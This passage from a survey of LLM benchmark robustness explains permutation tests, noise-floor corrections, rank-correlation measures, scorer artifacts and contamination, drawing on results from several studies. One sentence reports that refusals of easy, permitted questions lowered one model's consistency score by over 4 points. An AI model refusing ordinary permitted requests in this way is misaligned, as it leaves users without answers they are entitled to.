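Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a method for testing whether a change affected one particular question. A single answer before the change and a single answer after it could differ by chance, so they collect several answers to each version, measure how far the two groups differ, and then shuffle the answers between the groups many times. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the original one, chance is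 an unlikely explanation. Shuffling reuses the same answers, so it needs no further calls to the model.

Rauba and colleagues compare the meaning of the answers, but the procedure also works when answers are marked right or wrong. Suppose a model gets the original question right in 18 of 20 attempts and the changed one in 11 of 20. If the 40 results are shuffled at random between the two versions, about 3% of shuffles give a difference of seven or more, so the change probably had an effect. Across 500 items, though, the usual 5% threshold would flag up to about 25 by chance.

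### Meaningless text before the question

The largest study of this kind on recent models, *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), placed about 21,000 characters of random letter strings, such as "nwz grfogdm qzdk", in front of benchmark questions. The study filtered out strings that resembled common English words. Using random strings avoids the dispute over GSM-NoOp, because no reasonable reader would think they bear on the answer.

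The experiment used up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions). Each of the eight models answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice with each of ten passages. The models ran at temperature 1, with reasoning switched off or, if that was not possible, at its lowest setting.

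#### The two measures

For question i, let s_i0 be the model's probability of answering correctly without added text and s_ij the probability with passage j. With M passages, the average change is

Δ_i = (1/M) Σ_j s_ij − s_i0.

Instability is the average of |Δ_i| over all questions. It counts gains and losses alike, so they can't cancel out. Worst-tail Degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions that lose the most.

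In the four-item example, with A as the original, Δ is 0, −0.5, +0.5 and 0 for items 1 to 4. The average change is 0 and Instability is 0.25. Four items are too few for a worst 10%, but the worst quarter is just item 2, with a loss of 0.5.

Instability averages over the passages before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects from different passages can cancel out. If a model solves a question half the time without added text, every time after one passage, and never after another, Δ_i is 0. The measure captures the average effect of adding random text to the prompt, but little of the difference between one text and another.

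#### Estimating the noise floor

Both measures are above zero even when the text has no effect, since chance alone makes some questions look better and others worse. Zhang and colleagues estimate this floor with a bootstrap, a method that treats the collected answers as a stand-in for all the answers the model could give:

1. Take the 20 answers to a question without added text. Suppose 14 are right.
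2. Draw 20 answers from this set at random, putting each one back after drawing it, and call them the baseline. Draw ten more pairs from the same set and call them the answers with added text.
3. Do this for every question, and compute both measures as if the data were real.
4. Repeat the procedure 1,000 times. The average of each measure is its noise floor.

Both groups come from the same 14 right and 6 wrong answers, so any difference between them is due to chance. For this question, their accuracy differs by about 12 points on average.

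Zhang and colleagues then subtract the noise floor from the measured value. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, subtracting 2.2 points of noise reduced Instability from 4.6 points to 2.4. Worst-tail Degradation fell from 20.6 to 10.0. Without this correction, both effects would have appeared about twice as large.

The correction isn't exact. A model that gets a question right 97% of the time has a 54% chance of getting 20 out of 20, and the bootstrap then estimates zero noise for that question, which makes the floor too low. But subtracting the whole floor removes too much from questions with a large real change, because random gains and losses partly cancel out around that change. For Worst-tail Degradation, the second error seems to be larger. As a check, Zhang and colleagues selected the worst 10% of questions using half of the answers and measured the loss on the other half, which removes the selection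 bias. On MMLU-Pro, this gave a higher figure than the correction did for all eight models, including 12.0 points for GPT-5.5.

#### Results

The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro, with the noise floor subtracted from the last two columns.

| Model | Score without added text (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Worst-tail Degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
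| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Grok 4.20's score barely moved because gains on other questions offset a 21-point drop in accuracy on the worst tenth. Across the models, the most improved and most degraded tenths of questions accounted for 88% of all the change.

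GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models without reasoning. Its average score changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, and its Worst-tail Degradation was at most 12.2. Mistral Large 3, by contrast, lost 53 points on its worst tenth of GPQA questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average fell by 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose by 8.5 on GPQA. Low figures can also result from a low starting score. GPT-4.1 had an Instability of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it initially answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly, so its score could not fall much further.

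Zhang and colleagues print two of GPT-5.4's answers to a question that required computing 22/2 + 9, one with the random text and one without. In both, the model first chose option A, 19. Without the random text, it then worked through the sum, got 20 and switched to option H. With the text, it computed 11 + 9 as 19 and kept option A. Calculation errors like this made up 62% of the new mistakes they sampled from the MMLU-Pro questions on which performance fell sharply.

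The model that made that slip had to answer at once, and reasoning first makes answers more stable. Even a low reasoning setting sharply reduced both measures for GPT-5.4, although changes to the input still made it do much worse on some questions at the highest setting. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning setting, but asking it to think step by step cut its Instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3. The table therefore overstates the problem for people who let these models reason before answering.

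Later stages of training sometimes increased Worst-tail Degradation. Training Gemma 4 12B to follow instructions raised its MMLU score from 58.5% to 78.5%, but also raised its Worst-tail Degradation from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Zhang and colleagues read the probability of the correct letter directly for models they ran locally, including this one, so sampling noise does not affect the comparison.

#### Which questions change

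Zhang and colleagues found almost no overlap between models in the questions whose results changed. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.02. If results had changed on the same questions for every model, the cause would probably lie in the questions.

Noise can hide a real correlation, so they also split each model's answers into random halves and compared the changes in one half with those in the other. Within a single model, the halves had an average correlation of 0.73, so each model had its own repeatable set of sensitive questions. With this much noise, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

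Ambiguity doesn't explain the pattern either. Three judge models flagged questions that seemed ambiguous or incomplete, and the number of flags had no relation to how much GPT-5.4's results changed. Results were more likely to change on questions that the model answered sometimes right and sometimes wrong without added text, but this did not predict whether they would get better or worse. A benchmark's maintainers couldn't remove the instability by deleting a list of bad questions, because the list would be different for each model.

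Which questions are affected also depends on the kind and length of the added text. Zhang and colleagues replaced the letter strings with random words, web pages and earlier quiz questions, and the questions affected by one kind of text overlapped only partly with those affected by another (an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro). Even ten tokens of random letters had an effect, but for GPT-5.4 the questions affected by ten tokens were almost unrelated to those affected by 10,000 tokens.

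### Brittlebench: 15 changes on six benchmarks

Where Zhang and colleagues studied one kind of change in depth, Romanou and colleagues tested many in Brittlebench. They applied 15 changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, and ran two commercial and six open-weight models. The changes fall into four groups:

- Word-level: typos, missing function words, extra spaces, and merged or split words.
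- Padding: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation: an added persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrase: three kinds of rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

Some of these changes are severe. In the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of receiving typos. But a GPT-5 judge marked only five of 2,400 cases of the four riskiest word-level changes as having lost crucial information, for example because the phrase "greater than" was split.

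The table shows the clean score and, for each group, the drop caused by its most damaging change. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks. The word-level group had more chances to produce a large drop because it has six changes, while the other groups have three each.

| Model | Clean score (%) | Word-level (points) | Padding (points) | Augmentation (points) | Paraphrase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
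| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by a similar amount, regardless of the model's size. Padding had little effect on the two commercial models but greatly lowered the scores of some open ones, and quotation marks were usually the most harmful kind. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and it raised the scores of both Llama 3.1 models by about 2 to 3 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by rewording them in more standard language.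 The intervals around these averages are wide because the benchmarks differ. For GPT-5's word-level drop of 9.3, the 95% interval runs from 4.1 to 17.2.

A score can also drop for reasons that have little to do with understanding the question. On HumanEval, where the model writes a program, word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the misplaced spaces into their code, writing "numbe r" for the variable "number", so the programs no longer ran.

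Romanou and colleagues also tested whether step-by-step reasoning makes a model more robust. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average drop only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. This looks like a smaller benefit than Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-4.1, but the two studies used different models, changes and measures. When Zhang and colleagues added random text, GPT-4.1's average score on MMLU-Pro did not change, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The average drop would therefore have shown no benefit from reasoning, even though Instability was more than two-thirds lower with it.

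#### The share of variance

Romanou and colleagues split each model's variance between items and wordings, as in the four-item example. Their brittleness score is the within-item variance summed over all benchmarks, divided by the total variance. It was around one half for most of the open-weight models and above one quarter for the commercial ones.

Each model answered each version only once, so the score includes random variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe it as an upper bound on the effect of the wording. The bound can be very loose. If a model had a 70% chance of answering each item correctly regardless of the wording, testers who ran each of 15 versions once would attribute more than 90% of the variance to wording. With at least two runs per version, they could separate the variance between items, between wordings, and between runs of the same prompt.

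The score also depends on which changes the testers choose. A harsher set of changes would raise the score for every model, so it can be used to compare models within Brittlebench but isn't a fixed property of a model.

In the study, a single change to the input altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open-weight models and counts any swap, including one between two models with nearly equal scores. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how often the ranking would have changed even if the wording had stayed the same.

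#### High scores and the variance share

The variance share is hard to interpret when a model gets almost everything right. Suppose a model always solves 98 of 100 items and solves the other two in half of their versions. Its average is 99%, so the total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The within-item part is 2/100 × 0.25 = 0.005. The share is therefore about 50%, although only two of the 100 items are unstable.

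Suppose a second model always solves 50 items, never solves 30, and solves the remaining 20 in half of their versions. It has ten times as many unstable items as the first, and its within-item variance is 0.05. But its total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its share is only 21%. A reader who looked only at the share would think the second model was more stable.

The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. In Brittlebench, more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA was within items. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation. They argue that many models have reached a similar level on these tests, so they now differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. This is plausible, but the within-item share can also be high because few hard items remain, which reduces the variance between items. Reporting the within-item variance itself, or the number of items that flip,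 avoids this ambiguity.

### Being right every time

For a model close to the ceiling, the most useful measure may be the share of items it gets right in every version. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that differ in names, order or layout. The task stays the same within a family, but the correct answer may differ, so not all of the changes preserve meaning.

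Every model answers each question six times. If c of the n answers are right, the estimated chance that k answers in a row are all right is

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A model with five right answers out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its chance of being right four times running is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

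The more common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. For the 16 answers in a family, it was above 98.6% for 17 of the 18 models tested and 98.5% for the other. The table shows how much lower the results are when every answer has to be right.

| Model | Right on one try (%) | Right on four tries at one question (%) | Right on all 16 tries in a family (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
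| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The best five models are right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but they average 86% when all 16 answers must be right. Some of this drop is expected, because a model with a 97.8% chance of being right on every attempt would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than that. Its first two figures are nearly equal, so its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong every time, and it consistently gets most of the questions right.

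Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it sometimes answered correctly. Asking each question several times and taking the most common answer could help with the second group but not the first. Refusals also count as failures. In the last column, they lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by more than 4 points and did not affect the scores of the OpenAI and Google models.

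Reasoning again helped more with text than with images. When Gemini 4 Carbon used low instead of high reasoning effort, its 16-try result fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks.

These figures do not show how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier panel had gotten it wrong. The last column also has no human result for comparison. Individual raters tried each original question once and solved 90.8% of them, but nobody tried the variants. If a person had a 90.8% chance of solving each of the four questions in a family, and the errors were independent, they would get all four right on a single pass 68% of the time.

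Kelly and colleagues found that different models tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but did much better on the other three. Zhang and colleagues found that changes in accuracy were different for every model. The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues first subtracted each model's normal accuracy on a question, which removes the effect of some questions being hard for nearly all models.

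## Changes in model rankings and errors made by the scorer

Many people use benchmarks to choose between models, so the ranking matters more to them than the exact scores. If every model loses 6 points when testers reword the questions, the ranking stays the same. But the ranking can change even when the average score barely moves.

### When a drop changes the order

Suppose model P scores 90% on a benchmark and model Q scores 80%. Rewording the input lowers P's score to 84% and Q's to 74%. Both lose 6 points, so P still leads by 10.

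Suppose model P starts at 90% and model Q at 89%. Rewording lowers P to 88% and leaves Q unchanged. The average drop is only 1 point, but Q now ranks above P.

If the two models originally score a and b, with a ahead, and their drops are Δa and Δb, the order reverses when

Δa − Δb > a − b.

Whether two models swap places depends on how unequal their drops are and how close their scores were to begin with, not on the average drop. When the scores are close, the original order may not mean much. On 1,000 items, the simple standard error of the difference between 90% and 89% is about 1.4 points, so P's one-point lead was not good evidence that it was the better model.

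Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. For K models without ties, let d_k be the difference between model k's ranks in the two lists. Then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd_k² / (K(K² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. If the top two of four models swap places, the rank differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. If the first model falls to last and the others each move up one place, the squared differences add up to 12 and ρ is −0.2.

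Kendall's tau is a similar measure, equal to the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. Four models form six pairs, so swapping the top two gives a tau of 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67.

Both measures depend heavily on which models are in the list. Swapping the top two models in a list of 23 gives a Spearman correlation of 0.999, although the swap matters as much to someone choosing the best model as it would in a shorter list. Adding models that are far better or worse than the rest also raises the correlation, because they are unlikely to change places with the others.

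### Rewording the questions

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on the benchmarks MMLU, SQuAD (finding answers in Wikipedia passages) and AMEGA (open-ended clinical questions, scored out of 50). They made two new versions of each benchmark. For the first, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. For the second, a program parsed each sentence and chose a grammatical change, such as from active to passive voice, and Llama then rewrote the sentence accordingly.

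| Benchmark | Average drop, synonyms | Kendall's tau, synonyms | Average drop, grammar | Kendall's tau, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, points) | 7.7 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap, points) | 3.4 | 0.93 | 2.7 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.3 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

Scores dropped the most on MMLU with synonyms, but the ranking hardly changed. The original MMLU scores ranged from 13% to 86%, and 19 of the 23 models lost between 7 and 10 points, so MMLU resembles the first example with P and Q. AMEGA resembles the second example because fifteen models originally scored between 34 and 40, so small differences in their drops were enough to reorder them. With synonyms, GPT-5 mini fell from 39.6 to 37.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 38.1 to 38.0 and overtook it.

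Some of these changes in rank are too small to matter. GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD with synonyms, but the four models that overtook it had started within half a point of it, on a test of 1,000 questions. It is also unclear how much the rankings would have moved if Kostić and colleagues had run the original questions twice, and the same is true of the ranking changes that Romanou and colleagues found.

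Some of the MMLU drop may come from faulty rewordings. One item asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, but the synonym version changes it to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory by name could reasonably hesitate. Faults like this would probably make most capable models miss the same items, which would lower their scores together without changing the ranking, so a stable ranking is not evidence that the rewordings were sound.

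*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini paraphrased each of about 53,000 questions five times, and the answer options stayed the same. Between 15% and 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark, received at least two different answers across the six versions.

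Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark by choosing one of the six wordings at random for every question. They then compared each model's original score with the middle half of its 1,000 new scores. On MMLU, the original score was above the middle half for 28 models, inside it for five and below it for one. But Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the ranking by median new score was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

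That result is weak evidence that the order of the best models is stable. The models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and most pairs were too far apart to swap, but the top five all scored between 83% and 87%. If only the order of those five had been reversed, tau would still have been 0.96, because just 10 of the 561 pairs would have changed. Using the median of 1,000 mixed versions also averages out the effect of any single wording, so a ranking based on one paraphrase could be less stable.

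Six models at the bottom of the list had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. Either these models chose the same option number nearly every time or the scorer read their output that way. Lunardi and colleagues took each answer from the single most probable next token, so a model whose response began with something other than a number could not get a fair score.

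### Changing one character

Many benchmark prompts show the model a few solved examples before the question it has to answer. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes only the character between these examples. It tests 30 characters, including a comma, a hash sign and a line break.

The gap in MMLU scores between the best and worst character was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, about 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. MMLU has thousands of questions, so chance cannot explain gaps of this size. The larger Llama 3.1 70B still varied by 16 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the gaps for the same four models were only 2 to 10 points.

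When the three smaller models all use the same character, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma with the other five. Llama 3.1 8B can come first only if each model gets a different character, for example a line break for Llama (52%), a hash sign for Qwen (42%) and a question mark for Gemma (31%). These scores support a narrower claim than the one Su and colleagues make, which is that the choice of character can put any model in the lead. The result is still a reason for caution about leaderboards that combine scores from different sources, because those scores may come from different prompts.

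Some of the sensitivity may come from an unclear prompt. When Su and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt identifying the character that separated the examples, Qwen's average MMLU score rose from 49.7% to 63.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B gained only about 3 points.

They also tested GPT-4o, whose score ranged from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an at sign. With 27 of the 30 characters, it scored between 65% and 79%. They could not read the probabilities of GPT-4o's answers, so they had to extract each answer from its text. The standard extraction rule failed, so they wrote a new one. Because the scores depend on this custom rule, the 46-point gap could reflect different answers, answers in a different form, or both.

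### How much sensitivity comes from the scorer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers have mistaken many scoring errors for sensitivity in the models. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates differed in their instructions, option labels and requested answer format.

They scored the answers in two ways. The first method was traditional. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, which was possible only for the four open-weight models. For two of the open-ended benchmarks, they extracted the answer and compared it with the reference answer by fixed rules. In the second method, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the model's written answer matched the reference answer.

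The template can easily disrupt the first method. One of the 12 templates instructs the model to reply "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so its probability of starting with "A" or "B" may be a poor predictor of the option it would go on to name.

To measure the effect on rankings, Hua and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation for every pair of templates and averaged the results.

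| Benchmark | Option probabilities, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy varied from 25% to 90% across templates when the scorer compared option probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers. A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the traditional scorer recognizes algebraically equivalent answers, and its average correlation was 0.96, the same as the judge's.

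This is strong evidence that some of the reported sensitivity was an artifact of scoring, but scoring does not explain all of it. On GPQA, the judge raised the correlation for the four open-weight models only to 0.50, so their order still depended considerably on the template. The correlation for all seven models was higher, at 0.90, mostly because adding three commercial models made the list easier to rank.

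For multiple-choice questions, the comparison also changes both the scoring method and the output being scored. The first method used option probabilities, while the judge scored written answers. A model might assign the highest probability to option B as its next token but give option C in its written answer.

The best evidence on the remaining sensitivity comes from Hua and colleagues' human raters. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The answers to a question were either all correct or all incorrect for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA. Because people did the marking, an automatic scorer cannot have caused the differences on the remaining questions. The GPQA figure has a standard error of about 7 points. It also counts a question as changed if a single template out of 12 gives a different result, which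 is a strict standard on a benchmark where model confidence is often low.

Hua and colleagues varied only the templates, so their results cannot explain the drops that Kostić and colleagues found after rewording the questions. On SQuAD, Kostić and colleagues scored the same answers in three ways, and the average drop after synonym substitution was 4.2 points for exact matches, 3.4 for word overlap and 1.8 for similarity of meaning. The last two give partial credit, so the units are not quite comparable, but exact matching seems to exaggerate the drop and not to account for all of it. Zhang and colleagues also found changes on the free-form questions in SimpleQA, where nearly all the large changes they examined involved invented facts.

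A scorer can also distort a ranking when nobody changes the prompt. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 open-weight models to end every response with "Final answer:" and their answer. They scored the responses with text patterns and compared the results with a language model's judgments, which agreed with human raters 97.5% of the time. They separated two kinds of error:

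- A parsing failure, where the scorer cannot find an answer. This accounted for 29 of the 30 points that Llama 3 70B lost on open-ended mathematics, and the model fell 13 places in the ranking.
- A matching error, where the scorer finds the answer but does not recognize that it is correct, for example because the model wrote more than the letter. This accounted for 23 of the 24 points that Qwen3 32B lost on multiple-choice questions. It fell 18 places, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B rose six.

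The way the scorer handles a single space can change which model ranks higher. Multiple-choice prompts often end with "Answer:", and the scorer then compares the probabilities of the answer letters. The software can treat the space after the colon as part of the prompt or as part of the letter's token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested both options on 15 models. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the space in the letter's token. Those gaps are small, but on another benchmark, HellaSwag, the same choice changed Qwen's score by more than 11 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the two options was no longer statistically significant once the model reasoned step by step before answering.

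These choices make it hard to compare scores across studies. On MMLU's original questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 54% in Lunardi and colleagues' test, 63% in Kostić and colleagues' and either 67% or 69% in *Mind the Gap*, depending on how the space was handled. The studies used different prompts and selections of questions as well as different scorers.

### Telling a changed answer from a misread one

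In one test in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) checked whether a wrong hint lowered a small model's accuracy. The scorer marked 154 of 400 answers correct without the hint and none of 400 with it, an apparent drop of 38.5 points. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that every one marked wrong contained the correct answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt had asked for. The scorer had treated the marker as part of the answer, and the hint had changed how often the model included it. When the researchers deleted the marker and ran the same scorer again, it marked all 800 answers correct.

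Testers can look for this kind of error in any stability test:

1. Save the full outputs for the original and changed items, along with the scores.
2. Score both sets again with a different kind of scorer. If the first used text patterns, the second can be a language model that sees the question and the reference answer.
3. Compare the two scorers item by item. If both find that a right answer became wrong, the answer probably changed. If only the first does, it may have misread one of the outputs.
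4. Have people mark the outputs on which the scorers disagree, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing which version of the question each output came from.
5. Report both scores. Pagadala and colleagues kept their original scores and reported the corrected ones separately, which prevents testers from choosing a scorer after seeing which result they prefer.

In the example of a model that fell from 900 correct answers to 840, suppose the second scorer accepts 900 answers to the original questions and 850 to the reworded ones. If the human check supports these counts, misreading by the first scorer accounts for 10 of the 60 lost answers. If the second scorer instead accepts 910 and 850, the first scorer was too strict with both versions but didn't cause the drop. Rescoring doesn't show whether the rewording was faulty in either case, because a model can give a clear, correctly read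 answer to a question whose meaning has changed.

The sample needs to be large enough. After the rewording, the first scorer marked 160 answers as wrong. If people check 50 of these at random and find no misreadings, the true misreading rate could still be almost 6%, or about nine of the 160, which is nearly the whole effect they are looking for. It is therefore better to check every disagreement between the scorers first, but a random sample is still necessary because both scorers may make the same mistake.

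A language model may not be a reliable second scorer. In Hua and colleagues' study, the model agreed almost perfectly with human raters on ARC-Challenge (a kappa of 0.98) but less well on NarrativeQA, which asks open questions about stories (0.67). The human raters also agreed less with one another on NarrativeQA, so some of the answers were probably hard to mark.

The wording of the judge's own instructions can also affect its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges with differently worded but equivalent instructions for choosing the better of two responses. Regardless of wording, GPT-4o mini preferred the same response for eight of 10 questions and GPT-4.1 mini for seven. The test was small, and choosing the better response is harder than comparing an answer with a reference. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that one judge's verdicts were malformed 33% of the time with one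 template and 12% with another, so much of the apparent disagreement between the templates came from unreadable verdicts. Testers should therefore choose the judge's instructions in advance and use the same ones for both versions of the benchmark.

A benchmark also needs a rule for answers that its scorer cannot read. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) sends answers that match no text pattern to a language model and excludes any that remain unresolved. It also records which method produced each verdict, which shows whether a change to the input made more answers unreadable. However, excluding answers can hide a real loss. If a model gets 840 of 1,000 items right and 100 wrong, and the other 60 answers are unreadable, excluding the 60 gives a score of 89%. Counting them all as wrong gives 84% and counting them all as right gives 90%, so it is safer to report that range.

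If the original test compared option probabilities, there are no written answers to rescore. The testers have to rerun the model with written answers to both versions, then check whether the drop or the change in ranking also appears in the new scores.

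## How overfitting differs from fragility

Once testers have ruled out chance, faulty rewordings and scoring errors, the remaining explanations for a fall in score from 90% to 84% are that the model is fragile or that it has overfitted to the benchmark.

Benchmark overfitting is how much higher a model scores on a benchmark's own items than it would on new items of the same kind. Fragility is the drop in performance that changing the input would cause even if the model had never been exposed to the benchmark. Measuring overfitting therefore requires new items, and measuring fragility requires changed versions of unseen items.

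### Three sources of overfitting

A model can overfit because its training data contained the benchmark's items, which is known as contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for this in four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Each model was given a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then allowed to keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a typo in one of them, and 80% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K.

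The researchers then counted every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. ERNIE could probably have solved some of those items without having seen them, so the 16.6-point drop is the most that having seen the detected items could have added to its score.

Overfitting can also arise when nobody trains on the test items, because developers choose between models by their scores on the same test, which is called adaptive overfitting. According to *LLM Olympiad* (2026), companies tested up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published only the best. Suppose 27 versions of a model are equally good, and chance moves each one's benchmark score independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 2 points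 too high on average, and the winner will lose that advantage on new items.

Finally, a model may have learned habits that suit a benchmark's wording or format. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In the published results, those versions led the base model by 27 points on average. The lead almost disappeared after Wang and Heckel briefly trained every model on the task itself. They used one solved example, followed by the benchmark's own questions without the answer key, and rewarded each model for agreeing with its own most common answer.

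They conclude that much of the lead came from familiarity with the task. The brief training may also have improved the base model's reasoning, so the result doesn't prove that format explains the whole lead. Memorizing the test questions probably doesn't explain it, because models trained on half of the MATH500 benchmark did almost equally well on the other half. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger system's answers, kept its advantage.

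Whether a format habit counts as overfitting depends on what "new items of the same kind" means. The habit helps just as much on new questions in the same format, so testers will notice it only if they also change the format. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) sorts inflated scores by whether the advantage disappears on rewordings of the same items, on new items made in the same way, or on a different benchmark for the same skill, and calls all three contamination, regardless of the cause.

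### Fragile, overfitted, both or neither

The table shows how five imaginary models might score on a public benchmark and on a fresh test set of equal difficulty, each with and without the same kind of rewording.

| Model | Public items (%) | Public items, reworded (%) | Fresh items (%) | Fresh items, reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fragile nor overfitted | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Fragile only | 90 | 84 | 90 | 84 |
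| Overfitted to the exact wording | 90 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Overfitted, with an advantage that survives rewording | 90 | 90 | 84 | 84 |
| Fragile and overfitted | 90 | 84 | 85 | 82 |

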